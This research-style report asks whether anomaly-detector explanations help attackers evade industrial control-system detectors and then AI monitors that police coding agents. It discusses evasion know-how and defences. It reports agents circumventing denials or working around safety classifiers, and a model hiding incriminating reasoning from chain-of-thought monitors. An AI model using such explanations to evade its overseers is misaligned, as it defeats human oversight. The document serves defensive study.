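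A label is the closest equivalent to an alarm with no explanation. One attacker in the label-only test had no explanations but could compute gradients from five surrogate models. This attacker succeeded 39% of the time after 8,000 queries, compared with 100% for an attacker who received the target's own gradients. A surrogate may therefore be a poor substitute for a released explanation when the model is complex, so the more reassuring reading of Zhang and colleagues' results may not hold for such models.

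Gradients reduced the number of queries an attacker needed by a factor of about ten, but some other explanations helped much less. When the classifier released the size of each gradient value but not its sign, the factor was three to five if it also returned probabilities and about two if it returned labels. LIME gave only a limited improvement. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, reduced the number of queries by a factor of two or three at best. Quan and colleagues did not test a ranked list of components, which reveals less than a full gradient.

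Their mathematics helps explain why gradients were so valuable. Without an explanation, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the classifier's responses to random changes. For a model with n inputs and B random trials, the total variance (the noise) of the estimate is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{n+1}{B}\,\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$$

where ∇f is the true gradient. The noise grows with the number of inputs, and an explanation reduces it by pointing the search in roughly the right direction. An image for this kind of classifier typically has about 150,000 values, while a 50-step window of SWaT data has 2,550. With the same number of trials and a gradient of the same size, the estimate for the plant would have about one fifty-ninth of the noise. An attacker who could experiment freely on a plant detector would therefore have much less need of an explanation than the table suggests.

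### What changes in a plant

Mangiacapre and colleagues' attacker could change one value and leave the other 59 alone. In a plant, changing only a tank's level reading makes it disagree with the flows into and out of the tank. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes detectors that check such relationships using rules about which sensor and actuator states can occur together. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, replaying only some of a plant's readings often made an attack easier to detect. Altering only the sensor that contributed most to an alarm may therefore be a poor way to evade a detector.

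Zhang and colleagues point out that network traffic also has constraints, since some features can't change without breaking the attack and others are calculated from one another. But an attacker can learn many of these constraints from public network standards, whereas the relationships between a plant's readings depend on its particular tanks, pipes and control logic.

Network attackers also generate the malicious traffic, so they have considerable control over the detector's input. An attacker in a plant may be able to alter only the readings that pass through one controller. In Xaviar and Ardakanian's study, explanations helped the attacker choose which five sensors to alter. An attacker restricted to one controller has fewer sensors to choose from, and an explanation that points to a sensor elsewhere in the plant may not help.

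Trial and error is also much slower and riskier. The detector that Erba and colleagues used for WADI averaged its score over 60 seconds, so 1,000 separate trials would take almost 17 hours, and each failure could alert an operator. The attacks that Quan and colleagues tested would be impractical under those conditions. But an attacker who can't experiment also can't use the detector's decisions to find out which sensors are important. A few leaked explanations might then help more than they would on a computer network, unless the attacker has recordings good enough to build a surrogate or to replay.

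Finally, Mangiacapre and colleagues' detector classifies each connection once, from its first ten packets, while a plant detector keeps producing scores for as long as the manipulation lasts. If a plant detector made one decision per second, an attacker who evaded 94% of those decisions would still be classified as anomalous about 216 times an hour. Whether an operator saw an alarm would depend on how the detector smoothed its scores.

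These differences have conflicting implications, so evasion rates from network detectors can't show whether explanations help attackers evade detectors in plants. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, a survey by Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), calls explainable AI in security a "double-edged sword" because it can also expose a model to attack. But a limited search found no study that measured how much an industrial detector's own explanations help an attacker who already sees its alarms. Even Xaviar and Ardakanian's attacker generated explanations only for a surrogate model.

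### Using attributions to recognise manipulated inputs

Attributions can also help the defender. A manipulated input may look ordinary but make the model rely on unusual features. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether these unusual attributions could reveal evasion attempts. They computed SHAP values for malicious traffic that had not been altered to evade detection, and trained an autoencoder on those values instead of the traffic itself. The autoencoder flags an input as manipulated if it reconstructs the input's SHAP values poorly.

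The data came from a test network of 105 internet-connected devices. For each of three standard evasion attacks, the researchers tested 10,000 manipulated and 10,000 unmanipulated samples. The new check missed 52, 0 and 96 of the manipulated samples, while a comparison model missed 1,023, 790 and 3,351. The new check wrongly flagged 45 of the unmanipulated samples, compared with 265 for the comparison model. The attacks could change attributions substantially. One feature rose from 33rd in importance out of 39 to second or fourth, depending on the attack.

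Two problems in the paper make these results less certain. It describes the comparison model in one place as trained on examples of manipulated traffic and in another as trained only on clean data, so it is hard to judge how strong a baseline it was. The published attributions for two of the three attacks are also identical for all 39 features even though the detection results differ, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

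The false alarm rate of 45 in 10,000 is low for a test, but it might also be a problem in a plant. At one check per second, it would produce about 390 false alarms a day without smoothing. The check can run without showing anyone the attributions, so it need not give an attacker more to read.

The attackers in this test knew everything about the intrusion detector but did not try to fool the additional check. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) found that many attacks on time-series classifiers visibly disturb the explanation, but an attacker can also change the classifier's decision while keeping the explanation close to normal.

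## Who can see the explanations and how disclosure can be limited

Most of the attackers in the evasion experiments computed their own explanations. An operator's explanations can help an attacker only if the attacker sees them, which depends on where the plant displays, sends and stores them. How much they help depends on what else the attacker finds there.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

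Oksuz and colleagues sorted the 25 studies in their review by how the attacker obtained the explanation, and found five methods. The studies mostly concern models that classify images or personal records, so a method that is common in these studies may be rare in an industrial plant.

Most of the studies assume that the attacker sends the model an input and gets an explanation back. Such free querying is unlikely in a plant, because an attacker would have to alter live readings and risk discovery with each attempt. A tool that answers operators' questions about past events would be an exception. Large language models typically run on business networks, potentially on data exported from the plant, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner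 agencies. An intruder with a stolen office account might reach such a tool without entering the control network.

Attackers can also derive explanations themselves, usually from a surrogate model, as in several of the evasion experiments. In a plant, this requires good recordings or access to the detector's decisions, so its likelihood depends on how well the plant protects its process data.

Third, an attacker can steal or intercept an explanation that the system produced for someone else, or obtain one that was shared carelessly. This is the most likely route in a plant, where explanations can appear in stored alarm records, operator screens, shift reports and support requests to a vendor.

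The studies of this route gave the attacker more than a stolen report, though. Luo and colleagues reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values, but their attacker first submitted its own inputs to learn how inputs relate to explanations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reconstructed images from explanations that an attacker might steal, and they also let the attacker query the model and learn from a separate set of images. Someone with only a plant's alarm records would be worse off, unless the records included the readings along with the explanations.

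Privileged access means access to information that normally only a model's owners or developers have. In a plant, this information would be on the server that runs the detector, the engineers' computers and the vendor's systems. An attacker who can copy the detector from any of these would gain almost nothing from the explanations shown to the operator.

Finally, an organisation may release a general description of a model, such as a simpler model that imitates it. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) found that these imitations could reveal more about who was in the training data than the original classifier did. Plants have little reason to publish such a description, but an operator might give something similar to an auditor or a research partner. Limiting later queries does not restrict what people can learn from a description that has already been shared.

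### What intruders took in 2025

Dragos (2026), a company that sells security products for industrial systems, reports that intruders took alarm data from industrial companies in 2025. One group, which it calls VOLTZITE, has technical similarities to Volt Typhoon, which US agencies link to the Chinese government. Dragos observed VOLTZITE taking configuration files and alarm data through engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to change how controllers behave. The group was trying to learn which operating conditions would shut a process down.

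A second group, AZURITE, took alarm data, network diagrams and process information, also from engineering workstations. Dragos believes the group wanted this material to develop later attacks. From March to July 2025, a third group, KAMACITE, scanned industrial devices in the United States, including operator screens, motor drives and meters.

These observations show that capable intruders reach the places where a plant would keep explanations, and that they consider alarm records worth taking. However, none of the observations concern explanations from learned detectors. The alarm data were presumably the ordinary kind, which a control system produces when a reading passes a fixed limit. Wanting to know what stops a process is also different from wanting to evade a detector.

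Many plants may be exposed in this way. According to Dragos's *Launched*, a summary of the same annual report, 81% of the company's assessments found poor separation between office and plant networks, and only 46% found adequate monitoring of the plant network. The assessments were of Dragos's clients, who may not be typical.

Intruders may also have time to collect many explanations. Ransomware groups remained in industrial systems for an average of 42 days, according to Dragos. A detector with one false alarm every three hours would produce about 336 explanations in that time. An intruder who found an archive could take years of explanations at once.

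However, an intruder who can reach the alarm archive can probably reach other useful data too. Plants keep past readings in databases called historians, and the replay attacks on the water systems required only a recording of normal operation. An engineering workstation might even hold the detector. An intruder who steals both the readings and the detector gains little from also having the explanations.

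Explanations should therefore leak the most additional information when they reach places that the readings and the model do not, such as an emailed shift report or an assistant on the office network. A plant that restricts its explanations but leaves its historian open still exposes the data that is more useful to an attacker.

### Which routes each defence can close

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence covers all five routes. The table applies their analysis to a plant.

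| Defence | What it can limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and retention limits | Theft of stored explanations | Stolen passwords, permitted sharing, surrogate models |
| Coarser explanations | What a query or a stolen report discloses | Surrogate models, privileged access |
| Added noise | What a query or a stolen report discloses | Surrogate models, averaging over many reports |
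| Differential privacy in training | What any output discloses about single training records | Copying the model, reconstructing the explained readings |
| Query limits | Repeated direct queries | Archives, surrogate models, queries spread over several accounts |

Four of the five rows include an attacker who builds a surrogate of the detector. Defences applied to the explanation can't stop this attacker, because they don't need the explanation. The differential privacy row leaves this attacker out, but differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either.

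### Access control and retention

To protect reports from theft, Oksuz and colleagues recommend standard security measures: checking the identity of anyone who requests a report, giving each person only the access they need, encrypting reports, deleting them after a set time and logging who reads them. They class these as proposals because none of the attack studies measured their effect. Theft is the most likely way for an attacker to get explanations in a plant, and these measures address it without making the explanations less detailed for authorized readers.

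In 73% of the incidents Dragos has responded to, intruders used compromised credentials for remote access or for the intermediate computers that lead into a plant network. Most access controls cannot distinguish such an intruder from an employee.

Deleting old explanations reduces the number an intruder can find. A detector that raises one false alarm every three hours produces 2,920 explanations a year, and deleting each one after 30 days would leave about 240 stored at any time.

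Deleting old explanations would also take them away from investigators. With a 30-day limit, records from the start of a ransomware intrusion of average length would be deleted before the intrusion ended. Dragos also found that 30% of its incident response cases began with an operational problem that the plant's owner couldn't explain, and earlier explanations might help in those cases. Offline storage would keep old explanations available to investigators and out of reach of most intruders, but access would be slower.

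### Coarser explanations

An explanation can name components without giving numbers, or name only a stage of the plant. Either option greatly reduces the maximum amount of information a report can disclose. For SWaT's 51 components, a full set of errors stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 1,632 bits. An ordered list of ten components carries at most 55 bits, an unordered list at most 34, and the name of one of the six stages fewer than 3.

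Those are upper limits on information. No published study appears to have measured to what extent coarser explanations hinder evasion in a plant. The nearest evidence comes from the attacks on a photograph classifier, where gradients without their signs helped the attacker less than full gradients but still reduced the number of queries needed.

Limiting disclosure hinders operators to varying degrees. In the *ShaTS* experiments, grouped explanations identified the right stage more often than the right component, so the coarser answer was more reliable. But a stage of SWaT contains eight or nine components on average, and operators still have to find the faulty one. Practitioners in the survey by Fung and colleagues also gave poor ratings to lists that often left out the true cause.

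Counterfactuals are harder to make coarse because they are useful for their specific readings. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that counterfactuals can show an adversary which change to an input would alter the output, with potentially serious consequences in critical domains. Aïvodji and colleagues found that more varied and realistic counterfactuals made models easier to copy. A defender may therefore have to limit the number, variety or precision of counterfactuals, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, but each limit makes them less useful. A plant could also reserve counterfactuals for the engineers who maintain the detector.

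Rounding or hiding the anomaly score would be pointless if users could still see every sensor's error, because they could calculate the score from those errors. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with MemGuard, which distorts a classifier's confidence scores to prevent membership inference. Attacks that used explanations still achieved an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885, where guessing would score 0.5, because MemGuard left the explanations unchanged.

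Leaving a sensitive sensor off the list may not conceal it either. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when neither was an input to the model, because other inputs were correlated with them. Sensor readings in a plant are often closely correlated too.

### Added noise

The effect of adding noise to explanations varies widely between attacks. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023) slightly distorted an image classifier's released explanations and measured the accuracy of an attacker's copy of the classifier. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the distortion changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. Evidently, a distortion that people can see can still leave enough structure to copy a model.

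In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) had much more success against membership inference by capping extreme values, masking some values and adding calibrated noise across a wide range of explanation methods. These measures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. The leakage reductions are relative, so if leakage means the attacker's advantage over guessing, an attack with a 20-point advantage would keep between 1 and 10.7 points.

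Neither experiment measured evasion. The less encouraging result, on copying a detector, is more relevant to a plant because copying is a likelier step towards evasion than identifying the detector's training records. That experiment tested only one simple kind of distortion, so a better-designed distortion might work.

Repetition weakens noise too. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test these defences against a fixed attacker, although a real one could combine many noisy explanations. If the noise in each explanation is independent and has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average of k explanations of the same event is

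$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If a detector explained a steady anomaly once a second, averaging the 60 explanations from one minute would reduce the noise to about an eighth of its original level. Drawing the noise once per alarm and reusing it would prevent this, though similar alarms on other days would still add information.

Noise also disrupts the lower places in the error ranking before it disrupts the top one. In the five-sensor plant, sensor 4 has an error of 1.0 and the others have errors of 0.1 or 0.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never displace sensor 4 from first place, but it would scramble the order of the rest. Operators often need those lower places, because the largest error usually did not mark the true cause in the tests by Fung and colleagues.

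### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training record has much influence on the result. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\kappa}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where κ and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a particular record makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's effect during training and adding noise.

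Patel, Shokri and Zick (2022) showed that the guarantee extends to any explanation computed only from the protected model. It does not cover other data that the explanation software uses, such as SHAP's background sample, which needs separate protection.

Differential privacy's guarantee suits a plant poorly because it covers single records, and one record may be one second of operation, nearly identical to the next. Protecting a whole hour as a unit multiplies the exponent by 3,600, so κ = 0.1 becomes 360 and the guarantee is meaningless. Differential privacy is also designed to preserve patterns that many records share, including the plant's normal behaviour, which an attacker has to imitate to evade a reconstruction-based detector.

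Oksuz and colleagues stress that private training also does not stop someone from copying the model or reconstructing the readings behind an explanation. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings for private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. In a plant, lower accuracy would mean more missed attacks or more false alarms.

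Applying differential privacy to the explanations is more promising. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) built it into software that generates counterfactuals. Attackers' copies of the model then matched the original's outputs less often, at close to the rate for copies made without counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. The experiment used tabular data. The defense would not affect an attacker who derives explanations from a surrogate model.

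### Query limits

Online services can cap the number of queries or look for query patterns that suggest someone is copying the model. Caps slow an attacker down, but Oksuz and colleagues doubt that query volume alone is a reliable sign of copying. An attacker can copy a model from counterfactuals with so few queries that it looks like normal use, and can divide the queries among several accounts.

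A plant detector that issues explanations only with alarms already limits, to some extent, how many it gives. A stricter limit could harm operators, who may need many explanations within a few minutes when something goes wrong. Limiting requests makes more sense for an assistant that answers questions about past events, where a sudden run of requests from one account would be worth investigating.

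### What official guidance asks of operators

Official guidance gives strong reasons to provide explanations, which weigh against keeping them secret. CISA and its partners, who represent seven countries, list lack of explainability among the risks of using AI in industrial plants because it can lengthen recovery and complicate troubleshooting. They advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. In an example about predictive maintenance, they recommend dashboards, ideally within the operators' existing screens, and a timestamped log of all the system's inputs and outputs.

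A plant that followed this advice for its anomaly detector would display explanations on the kind of screen that KAMACITE scanned. It would also log them alongside the readings they explain. The log would be useful for an audit or investigation, but an intruder who gained access to it would find the explanations and readings together.

However, the same guidance also recommends controlling who can view plant data, finding out how vendors use it, and not sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside parties. It gives priority to protecting network diagrams, asset inventories and descriptions of operating sequences, which have lasting value to attackers. A written explanation that names a pump and describes how a tank depends on it may contain some of this information.

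CISA also prefers designs in which the plant pushes data or summaries out and the AI system has no standing access to the control network. This prevents an intruder from using the AI system to get into that network, but it does not protect the summaries, which end up on a business network that more people can reach.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't discuss whether explanations could help an attacker evade detection. It also describes the adequacy of current explanation tools for industrial plants as an open question. Operators therefore have to weigh a known benefit against an unmeasured risk themselves. Withholding explanations altogether would be hard to justify on that basis. According to Dragos, 82% of organisations have no clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should prompt a security investigation, and an explanation could help staff decide.

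A more proportionate approach would be to show control-room staff a list of suspect components and their current readings, which they can see anyway. Exact errors, gradients and counterfactuals could be limited to the few engineers who need them. Operators would lose little if the list was accurate, but no one has tested this approach against an attacker.

### European law and the right to an explanation

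The European Union's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation, which raises the question of whether outsiders could demand one from a plant. The European Commission's *Article 86* page covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, to the detriment of their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to the systems in Annex III of the Act, except those under point 2.

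Point 2, critical infrastructure, covers AI systems used as safety components in running essential digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heat and power supplies, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The exemption therefore covers a safety-related detector in a water works or power grid. Even without the exemption, Article 86 would apply to few alarms, because a decision to inspect a valve does not normally have a legal or similar effect on anyone. Where it did apply, it would require the main elements of the decision, which need not include errors or gradients for each sensor.

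Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept that general date but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. However, Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much effect Article 86 can have before the later date.

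Only some plant detectors fall under point 2. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft guidelines from the Commission, gives two examples from electricity grids. A system that looks for anomalies to monitor critical functions such as grid stability is high-risk, but one used only for cybersecurity monitoring is not. To be high-risk under the draft, a system must also belong to an operator that its government has designated as a critical entity.

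Article 86 covers neither safety detectors under point 2, which are exempt, nor cybersecurity detectors outside Annex III. The distinction between them does affect what the plant's own staff receive, because Articles 12 and 13 of the Act will apply to new safety detectors under point 2 from 2 December 2027. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. European law will then let a plant refuse explanations to outsiders but require its safety detector's output to be interpretable to its operators, and the logs will add to the records the plant has to protect.

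## Whether the findings carry over to AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An attacker in a plant would usually have to steal a detector's explanations. Some AI monitors send theirs directly to the system they watch so that, for example, a coding agent can learn why a command was blocked and look for a safer one. The watched system may therefore get explanations far more easily than an intruder in a plant could. Whether it can use them to evade the monitor depends on several other conditions, some of which also differ from those in a plant.

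### What AI monitors report and to whom

Many AI monitors are themselves language models, so they can explain a verdict in prose. The AI company OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. A developer gives it a written policy and content to check. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then decides whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes developers using the results to improve the policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) recommends the model for internal use only, so its reasoning is meant for the developer's own staff.

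OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two monitors for a model released in September 2026. The first screens for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers pick out relevant material, and a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard assigns it a threat category and blocks high-risk responses. The second screens for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. It reads the agent's chain of thought and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams, and the internal version pages staff who can stop the work.

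OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can use. When Codex requests access beyond those limits, a second agent can decide whether to allow it. If the second agent refuses, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar feature called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first check that outputs only yes or no, and a second that reasons in writing about anything the first flags. Here too, the agent receives the reason for a denial. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most subscriptions would use this mode unless the user had chosen another.

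*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compares three ways of using a monitor's output. The first blocks a harmful request, and the second blocks it and adds an explanation. The third passes every request to the watched model with the monitor's label and explanation in front, so the model reads the explanation before it does anything.

### How often the watched system can try

An attacker in a plant risks alerting an operator with every failed attempt. A coding agent can try again immediately, but developers limit how many denials it can receive. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code hands control to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. By comparison, the attackers who copied income and credit models used 250 counterfactual explanations.

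Denials are also rare in ordinary use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. At that rate, an agent would need about 357,000 actions to collect 250 explanations.

The finding that someone attacking an industrial plant sees only a few explanations of past events therefore also holds for a single session with a coding agent. It holds less well if information passes between sessions, for example through saved notes or training on records of denials. It also holds less well for a person trying to misuse a chatbot, who can keep coming back, although OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that its monitors flag.

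### Whether it receives the reasons

The finding that an attacker must first get hold of the explanations does not apply to coding agents at all. But a coding agent, unlike a plant attacker, is usually not trying to evade detection. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in material it reads, or it has a goal of its own. When it introduced auto mode, the company said it did not see the last of these in practice.

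An agent can use the reason for a denial to correct its mistake. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Reasons also help after false alarms. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

Some agents try to get around a denial. In OpenAI's tests of what its models did immediately after one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to circumvent it in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found cases of its model Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. These and a related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Neither result shows whether giving the agent reasons for a denial made such attempts more common or more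 successful.

Attackers may also learn little from the reasons. OpenAI publishes the default policy for its reviewer, and Claude Code users can display the default rules, so a reason that cites one of these rules reveals only that the rule applied. This fits the finding from industrial plants that explanations add little for an attacker who already knows the detector well. But companies can add private rules to either product, and a reason based on a private rule could disclose it.

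### What the watched system can change

Changing only some of a plant's readings tends to expose an attack, because physics requires the readings to agree with one another. Text has no such constraint, since an agent can write the same command in many ways. The finding therefore does not carry over to a monitor that judges wording alone.

Anthropic's monitor has some protection against this. It is instructed to judge what a command would really do. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary, which might lead it to a bad decision. Including the commentary and the results of earlier commands made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic has since added checks on facts that an agent can't change by rephrasing its request, such as whether code is going to a public or a private repository. These checks serve a similar purpose to the tests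 of physical relationships in some plant detectors.

The results on replay attacks carry over poorly, because an agent can't show an old command to a monitor that reads the exact command about to run. Against such a monitor, knowing what normal behaviour looks like helps an evader less, while knowing how the monitor decides could help more. The small gap between black-box and white-box attackers in some plant experiments is therefore no evidence that explanations are harmless when AI systems monitor other AI systems.

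Monitors that read a model's chain of thought are closer to the case of industrial control systems, because the monitored model writes the text they check, much as a compromised controller supplies sensor readings. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI told it to.

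### Numbers, prose and how the decision was made

A plant detector can report an exact error for each of 51 components, while an AI monitor's written reason for its verdict may contain no numbers. The results on copying models from gradients therefore don't apply directly to written reasons. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the risk depends on whether an explanation preserves the particular information an attack needs. By that standard, one sentence naming the fact that decided the verdict could disclose more than a long list of numbers.

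One of Anthropic's incidents illustrates this. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Suppose the agent had been told that the reason was that the site was public. This would work like a counterfactual explanation, because it implies that a private destination might have been acceptable. It would also be good advice, since moving the report to an approved private location would remove the danger. In a plant, an attacker can change the readings so that the detector raises no alarm while the fault remains. A reason given by an AI monitor is dangerous in the same way only when the agent can meet the stated condition without making the action safe.

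A monitor's written explanation is also less certain to reflect how it decided. Reconstruction errors in a plant are values the detector computed, but OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given. The model's verdicts can also be wrong. The larger version got every label right for only 46.3% of items when OpenAI gave it several policies at once.

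In Claude Code, the second check produces the reasoning, which does not explain why the first check flagged the command. The finding from industrial plants that an explanation can describe a detector exactly therefore applies less well to written reasons. An inaccurate reason might hinder evasion, as inaccurate explanations did in Liu and colleagues' membership experiments, but it would also mislead human reviewers.

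### The case for transfer and the case against

The findings may carry over because both kinds of monitor turn evidence into a verdict, and any output beyond the verdict may show what it depends on. The inequalities given earlier for plants have no terms for sensors, so they also apply to AI monitors. Explanations also produced large gains in the experiments on photograph classifiers, which involved no plant physics.

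OpenAI's tests provide some direct support. The company told outside testers which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request, and it says this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have with the ordinary product. Its internal testers could read the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, which also made weaknesses easier to find. But OpenAI does not quantify either advantage. None of the four private organisations that took part found a bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

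The findings may not carry over because the usefulness of explanations depended largely on conditions in the plant, such as which sensors an attacker controlled and what recordings were available. An AI agent is limited instead by its sandbox and by what the monitor reads. The measured gaps of 0, 24 or 70 points in recall therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for an AI monitor.

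There is little other evidence. Oksuz and colleagues found that mature attack studies had barely covered text explanations or language-model interfaces. The mechanism probably carries over, but no one yet knows whether written explanations give an evader a large advantage or almost none.

### Sending reasons to reviewers

A monitor can explain its verdict to some recipients and not others. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions already shows explanations to users in some products, after it pauses the agent. A monitor that blocks individual commands could similarly send its full reasons to a reviewer and give the agent only the denial, perhaps with a broad category and a standard instruction to find a safer approach.

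Withholding the reasons for denials might make agents less useful. Codex recovered from more than half of its denials when it had the reasons, but Trębacz and colleagues do not report how often it would have recovered without them. If most of the benefit comes from the instruction to try something safer, agents would be only slightly less useful without the reasons.

Stored reasons also need protection. By default, Codex keeps the reviewer's transcripts in a folder on the user's computer, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the policy. An organisation that withheld reasons from the agent while it worked would have to withhold these records too, or use a separate system for the analysis.

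Human reviewers also have limited attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The study did not test whether a monitor's written reasons would have helped, but it suggests giving reviewers those reasons for a small number of serious cases.

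### Measuring leakage before release

A developer could test how much a monitor's reasons help an agent evade it, beyond what the denials alone reveal. The developer would give the same agent the same tasks and number of attempts, varying only whether it receives the reasons after a denial, and compare the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches with and without them. The developer would also need to record how often the agent finishes its task safely in each case, since withholding the reasons might make that less frequent.

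The test would need nearly 700 independent dangerous actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that share from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's first evaluation of auto mode had only 52 real overeager actions, of which the monitor missed 17%. In a set that small, a drop of 5 percentage points is fewer than three actions, so a developer would need to add synthetic cases.

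Oksuz and colleagues call for benchmarks that keep the task and the attacker's other knowledge fixed and vary only whether the system releases a label, a score or a fuller explanation. They also recommend testing combinations of outputs and stating who the adversary is. For an AI monitor, the adversary could be the monitored agent, the agent's user or someone who plants instructions in a web page, and each may see different outputs.

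Developers could adapt tests they already run to check whether a monitor's reasons help agents evade it. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tested it again on both the shared attacks and others it had withheld. Anthropic reports that the monitor's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The pilot did not measure the effect of the monitor's reasons, and attacks inserted into old records cannot change after a denial. Measuring that effect would require live agents, and developers would have to repeat the test for each new model, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reacted differently to the same kind of denial.
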